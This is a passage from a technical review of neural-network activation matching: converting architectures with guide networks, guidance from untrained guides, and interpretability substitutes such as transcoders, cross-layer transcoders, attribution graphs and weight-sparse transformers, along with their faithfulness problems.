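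| Method | ResNet-18 to fully connected | DINOv2 to per-patch | GPT-2 to recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive, CKA | 62.12% | 72.56% | 50.58 |
| Progressive distillation | 59.13% | – | 75.49 |
| Ordinary distillation | 46.11% | 69.47% | 58.19 |
| Linear adapters | – | 69.11% | 45.18 |
| No guide, matched compute | 40.01% | 68.72% | 119.44 |

On the fully connected network, progressive distillation achieves 86% of CKA's improvement without matching any activations. Ordinary distillation is 13 points worse. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from introducing the modules gradually.

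The results differ for the recurrent network, where progressive distillation does much worse than CKA. Subramaniam and colleagues infer that the guide's outputs are not enough to overcome the instability of training recurrent layers. But ordinary distillation reaches a perplexity of 58.19, and it achieves 84% of CKA's improvement in loss (the logarithm of perplexity). Training in stages may have caused the poor result, since the early recurrent modules had to learn through many frozen transformer layers.

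Linear adapters do better than CKA on the recurrent network, and also better than D-MNN, which reached 47.44. This supports the idea that matching internal activations helps, but not that CKA or something like it is necessary. On DINOv2 the adapters are more than three points behind. Subramaniam and colleagues did not try adapters on the fully connected network because the adapters would need too much memory. A full linear map between two of its early layers would have the same 40 billion weights that they had to avoid in the network itself.

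The paper's comparison with adapters contains an error. It lists results for the *Network of Theseus* method with trained and untrained guides as 71.45% and 72.56% on DINOv2, and 48.60 and 50.58 on the recurrent network. Elsewhere in the paper, all four figures are results with a trained guide. The first of each pair comes from a version that sets the learning rate and the length of each stage automatically, and the second from a version tuned by hand. The adapters still outperform both versions on the recurrent network.

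The hand-tuned version is laborious because every stage needs its own learning rate and number of epochs. The automatic version lowers the learning rate when the alignment loss stops improving and ends a stage when CKA exceeds 0.99 or after 100 epochs. It did slightly better on the recurrent network, but its accuracy was about a point lower on each of the two image networks, although Subramaniam and colleagues describe its results as slightly stronger.

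### Why DINOv2 can do without attention

The per-patch version of DINOv2 looks like the most surprising conversion because it has no attention, which is the only part of a vision transformer's blocks that moves information between patches.

Subramaniam and colleagues give two reasons why it can still classify images. When they plotted DINOv2's attention on ImageNet photographs, the maps were fairly sparse, so each patch was taking information from only a few others. And the network still combines its patches at the end, where it pools them to predict a single label. If $p_i$ is patch $i$ with its position, and $\phi$ is everything the network does to one patch, the prediction has roughly the form

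$$\text{label} = c\Big(\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(p_i)\Big),$$

where $c$ is the classifier. A patch with an eye and another with fur can each add evidence for "dog", even though neither affects how the network processes the other. The photographs in ImageNet mostly show one main object, which makes this kind of voting effective.

A per-patch network with matched compute, trained without DINOv2's activations, reached 68.72%, so most of the converted network's 72.56% does not depend on the alignment. The conversion is evidence that ImageNet classification needs little communication between patches. A per-patch module still cannot compute what attention computes, because it has no access to the other patches. At best, it can learn what attention typically adds to a given kind of patch.

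Subramaniam and colleagues caution that the same replacement may fail for segmentation, where the network has to label every part of the image. Segmentation has no final pooling step to combine evidence across patches, so the label for patch $i$ would depend on $\phi(p_i)$ alone. A plain white patch could belong to a wall, a van or a cloud, and identifying it would require information from the surrounding image.

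The gain in speed is also modest. The time for one image fell by about 12% on an H100, a data-centre chip (from 0.69 to 0.61 milliseconds), and by about 16% on an RTX 3090, an older consumer card (from 1.03 to 0.87 milliseconds). This speedup came with an 8.5-point drop in accuracy.

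## Matching the activations of an untrained network

A trained guide's activations reflect both its architecture and the features it learned, and either could help the target. A guide with random weights has the architecture but no learned features, so matching its activations separates the two effects. If an untrained guide helps as much as a trained one, the benefit can't be a transfer of learned features. The untrained sender in stitching is the same kind of control.

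### The geometry of random layers

An untrained network still treats some inputs as more alike than others. Take a wide layer with normally distributed random weights, followed by ReLU. For two inputs of equal length at an angle $\theta$, the expected dot product of their activations, relative to that of two identical inputs, is

$$\kappa(\theta) = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

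The formula gives 1 for identical inputs, about 0.32 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones. A fully connected layer applies it to the whole image, while a convolutional layer applies it to each small patch and adds up the results.

Suppose two images have identical left halves, but the right half of one is the negative of the other's. As vectors, the whole images are perpendicular, so the fully connected layer gives them a similarity of 0.32. Half of their patches are identical and half are opposite, so the convolutional layer gives them 0.5. The two architectures therefore produce different similarities between the same images before any training, and a loss such as CKA can transfer one architecture's pattern of similarities to the other.

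### Guidance during training

In *Training the Untrainable*, a 2024 preprint that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Subramaniam and colleagues trained the target on its task and on matching the guide at the same time:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}} + \sum_{i} \big[1 - \mathrm{CKA}(A_i^{\text{target}}, A_i^{\text{guide}})\big].$$

The guide stays frozen, and its layers are spread evenly over the target's. The researchers call this guidance, and they tested it on networks that ordinarily train badly. For ImageNet, the targets were a fully connected network with 50 hidden layers, one with three very wide layers, and a ResNet-50 without its residual connections. Three other tasks used sequences: copying a list of numbers, deciding whether a string of bits has an even number of ones (parity), and predicting the next token in WikiText-103.

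The table gives the preprint's results. The ImageNet scores are top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five best guesses. Random guessing would score 0.5%.

| Target and task | Guide | No guide | Untrained guide | Trained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep fully connected, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.65% | 13.10% | 7.50% |
| Wide fully connected, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 34.09% | 39.47% | 43.01% |
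| ResNet-50 without shortcuts, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 70.02% | 68.17% | 78.91% |
| Recurrent, copying | Transformer | 14.35% | 42.56% | 23.27% |
| Transformer, parity | Recurrent | 71.98% | 70.38% | 78.49% |
| Recurrent, next token (perplexity) | Transformer | 69.19 | 59.61 | 40.01 |

Untrained guides helped in four of the six cases, although they could not do the tasks themselves. The untrained ResNet-18 had a top-5 accuracy of 0.24%, and the untrained transformer had a perplexity of about 52,000, close to the vocabulary size.

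For the deep fully connected network and the copying task, the untrained guide did much better than the trained one. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that random activations are easier to match, since the CKA loss usually fell faster with untrained guides. For the deep network, most of the difference disappeared when they replaced CKA with a score that correlates the distances between pairs of inputs. The network then reached 11.74% with the untrained guide and 11.02% with the trained one.

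An accuracy of 13% is still very poor, but they emphasise that the network no longer overfits immediately, the way it does when trained alone.

Subramaniam and colleagues also fed random noise to an untrained ResNet-18 guide while the deep target network received photographs. The guide's activations then contained no information about the target's images, but the target still did much better than without guidance, though worse than when both networks received the same images. They take this as strong evidence that guidance transfers a property of the architecture. A simpler explanation is that noise images are all about equally unlike one another, so the target can lower the loss by keeping its activations for different photographs about equally far apart. That could help a very deep network whatever the guide's architecture, and an untrained fully connected guide would be a useful test.

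Another result does suggest that the choice of guide matters. They guided one deep fully connected network with a ResNet-18 and another with a vision transformer, then measured error consistency:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two networks are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would be if their errors were independent. The two guided networks had about the same error consistency with each other as the two guides did, but this doesn't show that each guided network made the same mistakes as its own guide.

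Guidance doesn't have to last long. When Subramaniam and colleagues removed the guide after 150 training steps, about 3% of one pass through ImageNet, the deep network still didn't overfit. This suggests that, at least for this network, guidance works mainly by providing a better starting point. MIT CSAIL's *Guided learning lets "untrainable" neural networks realize their potential* describes a similar warm-up on random noise before training on the real task. Duitama Cortes's MIT thesis, *GIM*, developed guidance into an initialization method.

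### Converting an untrained guide

Subramaniam and colleagues repeated all five *Network of Theseus* conversions with untrained guides. The first three columns of figures below give results with CKA (debiased CKA for GPT-2 Large). The last two give the untrained guide's gain over no guide as a share of the trained guide's gain, first with CKA and then with the nearest-neighbour loss, D-MNN. Perplexities are compared on a log scale.

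| Conversion | No guide | Untrained guide | Trained guide | Share of gain, CKA | Share of gain, D-MNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to fully connected | 40.01% | 60.85% | 62.12% | 94% | 103% |
| DINOv2 to per-patch layers | 68.72% | 70.39% | 72.56% | 43% | None |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 68.90% | 71.61% | 73.81% | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-2 to recurrent | 119.44 | 58.26 | 50.58 | 84% | 95% |
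| GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small | 28.01 | 25.10 | 24.98 | 96% | 93% |

For the fully connected network, training the guide added just over one point to a gain of about 21. For GPT-2 Large, the difference between the guides is far smaller than the variation between runs.

The converted network learned to classify images during the labelled training that followed conversion, and matching the guide made that training more successful. Subramaniam and colleagues describe conversion as preserving the guide's performance, but that can't explain these results because the guide, an untrained ResNet-18, had an accuracy of only 0.10%.

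Linear adapters give a similar result for the recurrent network. Its perplexity was 44.45 with an untrained guide and 45.18 with a trained one. Using adapters, the per-patch network reached 69.11% with a trained guide and 67.91% with an untrained one, which is slightly below the result without a guide.

Distillation from an untrained guide did worse than training without a guide. Progressive distillation gave the fully connected network 31.11% accuracy and the recurrent network a perplexity of 135.55. An untrained network's outputs have no useful relation to the labels, but its internal activations contain a good deal of information about the input.

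Random outputs can still be useful targets, though. Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, distilled students from randomly initialised teachers and found that linear probes worked much better on the students' activations than on the teachers'. However, a random teacher is a much weaker baseline than a network trained normally on labels.

The reverse conversions test whether a bad guide harms the target. Untrained guides lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy only slightly, about as much as the trained fully connected guide did. The ResNet-18 reached 68.90% without a guide, 68.06% after matching an untrained fully connected network, and 67.22% after matching an untrained recurrent one. If matching permanently imposed the guide's architecture on the target, a ResNet guided by a fully connected network should have lost much more accuracy. A network that already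 trains well seems to recover from a poor starting geometry during 100 epochs of labelled training.

### Discarding the guide before training

In *Transferring Architecture as an Optimization Prior*, Subramaniam, Katz and Cheung (2026) studied this effect on the starting point directly. They matched the target to a random guide on unlabelled data for three to six epochs, discarded the guide, and then trained the target normally for 100 epochs. They matched only the upper half of the target's layers because matching all of them gave inconsistent results.

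The main experiments tested whether a shallow network benefits from a deeper guide. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, for ResNets matched to their guides by CKA. Each column from the third onward is for a different untrained guide.

| Target | No guide | ResNet-10 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10 | 60.88 | 61.02 | 63.69 | 64.03 | 64.05 | 63.99 |
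| ResNet-18 | 68.16 | 67.54 | 69.00 | 70.57 | 71.29 | 71.71 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.43 | 73.19 | 74.01 | 74.50 | 77.00 | 77.54 |
| ResNet-101 | 76.11 | 75.69 | 75.88 | 76.00 | 76.16 | 78.80 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.05 | 76.12 | 76.91 | 77.00 | 77.10 | 77.09 |

Guides deeper than the target raised accuracy by up to 3.6 points in this table. A guide with the target's own architecture changed it by less than one point, and shallower guides usually lowered it slightly. The results were similar for GPT-2, vision transformers and another family of convolutional networks. A four-block GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 65.5 when matched to GPT-2 Large, compared with 69.2 when matched to a guide of its own size.

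The same-architecture control shows that matching a random network is not enough to produce the gain. The matched networks trained for a few more epochs in total than the baselines, which trained for 101, but so did the control.

Depth is probably not the only cause. The larger vision transformers are also wider, and ResNet-50 is wider than ResNet-18. The clearest evidence for depth comes from ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, which have the same widths and differ in the number of blocks. Subramaniam and colleagues built guides by repeating one block of the target until the guide was as deep as a larger network. These guides helped, but less than the real larger networks did.

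Matching for longer seems to add little. Here, matching an untrained ResNet-50 for a few epochs improved ResNet-18 by 2.4 points. In *Network of Theseus*, matching the same kind of guide for 325 epochs improved it by 2.7 points.

Subramaniam and colleagues also matched activations on Gaussian noise instead of real images or text. All the targets they tested still improved, so early exposure to real data can't explain the improvement. Unlike in the earlier noise experiment, both networks received the same noise, so the target could learn how the guide responds to particular inputs.

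Across pairs of networks, larger increases in similarity during matching generally went with larger gains in accuracy. In one experiment, the target was a vision transformer that divides images into patches 32 pixels wide, and the guide used patches 16 pixels wide. Their CKA was already about 0.95 before matching, and raising it further hardly helped. A loss based on nearest neighbours still had room to improve, and matching with it clearly raised accuracy.

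### Similar kernels give similar first updates

The paper's mathematical argument explains how the guide can affect training after its removal. Let $H$ be the matrix of final features for a batch of labelled images, with one row per image, and let $V$ be the weights of a linear classifier, all initially zero. The outputs are

$$F_0 = HV_0 = 0.$$

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to these outputs. In the first step, the gradient for the earlier layers is zero because it has to pass through $V_0$, so only the classifier changes. With learning rate $\eta$,

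$$V_1 = -\eta H^\top G, \qquad F_1 = HV_1 = -\eta HH^\top G = -\eta KG,$$

where $K = HH^\top$ is the feature kernel, the Gram matrix before centring. It determines how much learning from one image changes the output for another.

For example, take three images with

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

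The gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs is nonzero only for the first image, where a higher output would reduce the loss. With a learning rate of 0.1, the outputs become $(0.1, 0.08, 0)$. The third image's output doesn't change, but the second's rises almost as much as the first's because the network represents those two images similarly.

The target and the guide both start with outputs of zero, so they have the same $G$. Their outputs after one step therefore differ by at most

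$$\|F_1^{\text{target}} - F_1^{\text{guide}}\|_F \le \eta\, \|K^{\text{target}} - K^{\text{guide}}\|_{\text{op}}\, \|G\|_F,$$

where the operator norm $\|\cdot\|_{\text{op}}$ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. If the kernels are close, the target starts learning much as the guide would have.

A high CKA doesn't guarantee that the two kernels are close. CKA ignores overall scale and compares centred kernels, while the update depends on the raw ones. Even when the centred kernels are scaled to have Frobenius norm 1, a CKA of $1-\delta$ means they are $\sqrt{2\delta}$ apart, which is 0.2 for a CKA of 0.98.

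The argument also covers only the start of training. Subramaniam and colleagues extend it to later steps by assuming that the kernels change slowly, but their bound can grow exponentially with time, and 100 epochs on ImageNet take about 500,000 steps. They did find that matched targets stayed closer to their guides during training than ordinary networks did. The derivation doesn't explain why a deeper network's random kernel should be a better starting point, so the evidence for that is experimental.

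### Where a trained guide still helps

In the conversions to fully connected and recurrent networks, most of the gain comes from a better starting geometry, so the gain isn't evidence that the target acquired the guide's learned features. This holds even though the training loss directly rewarded similar activations.

Learned features seem to matter more when the guide's architecture contributes little. The ResNet-50 without shortcuts gained almost nine points when guided by a trained ResNet-50 but nothing when guided by an untrained one. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that the two architectures already impose similar geometry. This explanation fits the later finding that guides with the target's own architecture have little effect. In the parity task, too, only the trained guide helped.

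How much of the benefit comes from architecture rather than learning also depends on the method. For a recurrent network predicting text, matching an untrained transformer's activations improved the loss by 27% as much as matching a trained one's under guidance, but by 84% as much in the *Network of Theseus* conversion with CKA.

Some of the advantage of trained guides in *Network of Theseus* may come from inherited weights rather than from matching. The conversions of DINOv2 and GPT-2 to per-patch and recurrent networks replace only attention, so the target keeps the guide's trained feed-forward layers. The conversion from ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 avoids this problem because Subramaniam and colleagues build the smaller network from new blocks. In that conversion, using a trained guide instead of an untrained one raised the final accuracy by 2.2 points with CKA and 2.8 with D-MNN, which is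 better evidence that matching can transfer something the guide has learned.

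## Replacing parts of a language model with readable substitutes

Interpretability researchers replace parts of a network that people can't read with substitutes that people can read, then use the substitutes to explain how the original parts work. If a substitute reaches the right output in a different way, that explanation is wrong. A substitute therefore has to work the way the original does, while a converted network only has to do its task well.

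### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, built readable substitutes for feed-forward layers, also known as multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). A transcoder is a much wider layer in which, as in a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active at a time:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_d\, z(x) + b_d.$$

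Here $x$ is the input to the feed-forward layer. Training minimises

$$\|\mathrm{FF}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1.$$

The first term is the direct matching loss. The second sums the feature activations, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active but makes the match worse.

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input, so it describes the activations at one point in the model but not what the next layer does with them. To trace how a feature before the feed-forward layer affects one after it, a researcher still has to go through the original neurons, and the result holds for only one input. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so the researcher can read the connections between features from its weights.

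Suppose an early feature writes the vector $d$ to the residual stream and a feature in a later transcoder reads the stream with the vector $e$. If the early feature has activation $z$, it adds

$$z\,(d \cdot e)$$

to the later one before the ReLU. Only $z$ depends on the text. With $d = (2, 1)$ and $e = (1, -1)$, for example, the connection has strength 1 on every input. (Features can also affect each other through attention, which takes more work to trace.)

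The same calculation shows which tokens activate a feature in the first layer, without running the model on any text. For one feature in GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and similar surnames.

They also compared 50 transcoder features with 50 sparse autoencoder features, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the others, which is too small a difference to mean much. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two methods in a testbed where the true features are known. The output vectors of the transcoder's features had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, against 0.465 for the sparse autoencoder.

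### Replacing every feed-forward layer at once

In a deep model, several layers in a row may strengthen the same feature, and separate transcoders then produce a long chain of near-duplicates. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the features and the reconstructed output are

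$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_e^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_d^{k \to \ell} a^k.$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With $y^\ell$ for the original layer's output, the loss is

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat y^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,\, i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|w_i^\ell\|\, a_i^\ell\big),$$

where $w_i^\ell$ joins all the vectors that feature $i$ writes, to every layer, into one long vector.

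Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

The replacement model uses these reconstructions in place of all the feed-forward outputs and computes attention as before. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. As with other substitutes trained on the original's activations, errors build up from layer to layer.

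Agreement varies a good deal with the model and the prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion weights on the study's own prompts. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that a vision transformer performed close to the original when substitutes replaced only its late layers, and worse when they replaced every layer for all tokens.

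Matching each layer more closely doesn't necessarily preserve the model's predictions. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes substitutes trained with an extra "bridging" loss that helps them work with the original model's layers. Without this loss, the hidden states still matched closely, but the predictions diverged more when the researchers swapped substitute layers into the original model.

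### Error terms on a single prompt

A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the denominators used in normalisation, and hold both fixed. They also record what the transcoder got wrong at every layer and token,

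$$\epsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat y^\ell,$$

and add it back. The local model then produces exactly the original's output on that prompt. This agreement is guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that output only zeros would achieve it too, with the error terms doing all the work.

Holding these quantities fixed makes the interactions between features linear. Each feature's value before thresholding is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, input tokens and error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph has three main paths. They start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and each passes through features that promote the first letter of its word.

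Error terms appear in the graph as nodes that affect other nodes but have no causes. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens, and the rest began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the tokens. The errors are largest on unusual text. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

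Fixing the attention patterns also hides why the model attended to a particular word. For example, after "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues say that gaps like this make some of their graphs "essentially useless".

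### The same construction in an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied the method to FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that turns noise into a picture in four steps. Its first 19 blocks process the picture and the text prompt in separate streams that exchange information only through attention. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks, 32 in all.

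The activations change from one denoising step to the next, so each transcoder adjusts its input according to the step $t$:

$$x' = x \odot (1 + s(t)) + r(t),$$

where $s$ and $r$ are learned and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Without this adjustment, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The loss is the same as for an ordinary transcoder, except that it divides the squared error by the variance of the original layer's output, which differs greatly between blocks.

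To explain a feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, Mazur and colleagues choose a position in the picture and a denoising step. They fix the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and errors, as in the language model. If $h$ is the feature's value before the ReLU, then

$$h = b + \sum_{\text{features}} z_i\,(g_i \cdot d_i) + \text{errors} + \text{inputs}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the vector that an earlier feature writes, $g_i$ is the gradient of $h$ at the point where that feature writes, and $b$ is the sum of the constant terms. One backward pass through the network gives all these contributions. Repeating the pass for the most influential sources, up to 1,000 times, takes about 40 minutes on one H100 chip.

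A graph for a picture feature starts with about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature counts as a separate node at each position. Merging the positions leaves 900 to 1,000 nodes, and pruning the least influential ones reduces this to about 400.

Mazur and colleagues then test the graph on the original model by turning features up or down. Only the layer that contains the feature uses its transcoder, and the rest of the model runs unchanged. In one experiment, they tried to overcome the model's habit of giving an object a particular colour. Annotators labelled the pictures without knowing which had been altered. Adjusting features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than adjusting the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than adjusting the same number of features chosen because they were active at the same time as the target.

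The comparison shows that the graph adds something to a list of active features. But the comparison doesn't test every link in the graph, and the graphs cover only 16 of the model's 57 blocks.

### Sparse weights and bridges

Another approach is to make the whole network readable from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

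They looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the smallest set of neurons and channels that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with ordinary, mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects the opening mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found explanations for many of the remaining weights individually, which is not possible in dense models.

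Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to replace the largest models. Instead, they trained a sparse model to correspond to an existing dense one. A bridge connects the two models before every attention and feed-forward layer. Each bridge has an encoder $E$, which applies a linear map and then keeps only the largest values, and a linear decoder $D$.

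With $u$ for the dense model's activations and $v$ for the sparse model's, the training loss combines ordinary next-token prediction with two kinds of matching:

$$\mathrm{NMSE}(E(u), v) + \mathrm{NMSE}(D(v), u) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{dense} \,\|\, \text{hybrid}).$$

NMSE is squared error divided by the size of the target. A hybrid run starts in one model and continues in the other through a bridge, so the hybrid is a stitched network. But here training adjusts the sparse model's weights to make the join work, so a hybrid that performs well is not evidence that separately trained sparse and dense models have the same features.

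The bridges can carry an edit from one model to the other. Gao and colleagues chose a channel that records the type of quotation mark in a four-layer sparse model. They gave the models a string that opened with a double quote, changed the channel to its value for a single quote, and sent the change through the decoder. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, the prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. They moved a channel towards its value for "while True", which needs a colon, and the dense model became more likely to produce one, though the effect was weaker.

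Gao and colleagues call these two hand-picked examples preliminary. The examples show that the dense model uses a direction corresponding to the channel in the sparse model, but not that the two models compute that information in the same way.

### The right output by the wrong method

The central worry is that comparing outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same output in tests (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). Transcoders face a stricter test because they have to match the original after every layer. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after each step. Two algorithms that meet this requirement are probably the same, but a transcoder can still get a single layer wrong.

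Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs found this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The correct solution needs three active features for this point, so the sparsity penalty rewards a single feature that recognises the whole point and outputs it:

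$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

The transcoder learned such a feature, although the original layer treats $p$ like any other input.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the memorising feature matches the original layer at $p$ but not near it. At $p$, both output $(1, 1, 1)$ in the first three places. If we raise the first input to 1.2, the original outputs $(1.2, 1, 1)$, but the memorising feature outputs $(1.2, 1.2, 1.2)$.

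This suggests comparing derivatives as well as outputs. Olah added the penalty

$$\|J_{\text{original}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, a layer's matrix of derivatives. The memorising feature disappeared. Olah doesn't think a transcoder of a real model should match the Jacobian perfectly, because neurons that serve several features at once add small effects that have nothing to do with the feature of interest.

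### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders have more room to go wrong, since an early feature can write a later layer's output directly. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. Its four inputs are 1 or −1, and its answer is true if $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer computes

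$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

and the second adds these up, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. Each pair that differs contributes 1, so the result is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer that wrote the final answer directly. A circuit read from it would omit the second step, which the original model needs to produce its answer. Separate transcoders for each layer captured that step.

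Lange and colleagues blame the sparsity penalty. The penalty measures all of a feature's output vectors as one long vector, which is only three times as long when the feature writes equally strongly to nine layers as when it writes to one. Using nine separate features would incur about nine times the penalty of using one. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of their cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer.

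Lange and colleagues also compared separate transcoders with a cross-layer transcoder on Gemma-2 2B as it recited the MIT software licence, at the point where "sell" follows a list of verbs. In the separate transcoders, a general feature for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with a feature for words related to selling. Suppressing the verb feature changed the model's output from "sell" to "selling", and it had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no such verb feature, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which account of how the model recites the licence is right.

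Ameisen and colleagues had described this risk in the original paper. With separate transcoders, a prompt about Copenhagen produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it would hide any real interaction between Copenhagen and Denmark features along that chain.

Readers of an earlier online version disagreed about how much a skipped step matters. One cared only about cases where the circuit wrongly predicts behaviour on unusual inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange and colleagues replied that this standard is too weak, since two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still work differently. Correct predictions are enough if the purpose is to know what a model will do, but checking whether it carried out some intermediate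 reasoning requires a circuit that works the same way as the model.

They suggested penalizing each layer's output vector separately. Another reader tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how the features were spread across the layers.

### Checking predictions on the original model

An attribution graph predicts the effects of changing a feature, and researchers can test these predictions on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.72. Some of this agreement is built in, because a direct connection between two features is almost certain to have the predicted effect when attention is fixed.

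They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original and compared the effects at every later layer. After one layer, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where predicting no effect would give an error of 1. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on this test.

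In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied Olah's comparison of derivatives to real models. For Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that each closely copied a single neuron of the original layer. The remaining features alone reached about 0.05. Across 13 published transcoders, the copies typically made up around half of all feature activations in late layers.

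The features that copied neurons were also more stable across training runs. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with 32,000 features from different random starts. About 9,800 of the first transcoder's features reappeared in the second, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. If a feature depends on the substitute's random start, it is hard to argue that it belongs to the original model.

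It is unclear whether a trained substitute is needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of ordinary neurons can be as sparse as those made of sparse autoencoder features. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found neurons clearly worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found neurons worse when they kept only the most active ones. When they added a trained linear map to the layer's output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's than with a transcoder, although the layer's output was further from the original. This comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the map was trained partly on the model's predictions, which the usual transcoder loss does not include.

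Transcoder features do respond to some patterns that individual neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at 1,500 common two-word phrases and found a transcoder feature that responded to the phrase in 76% of cases, but they found almost no neurons that did. They are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases as separate features.

### Small circuits on unusual inputs

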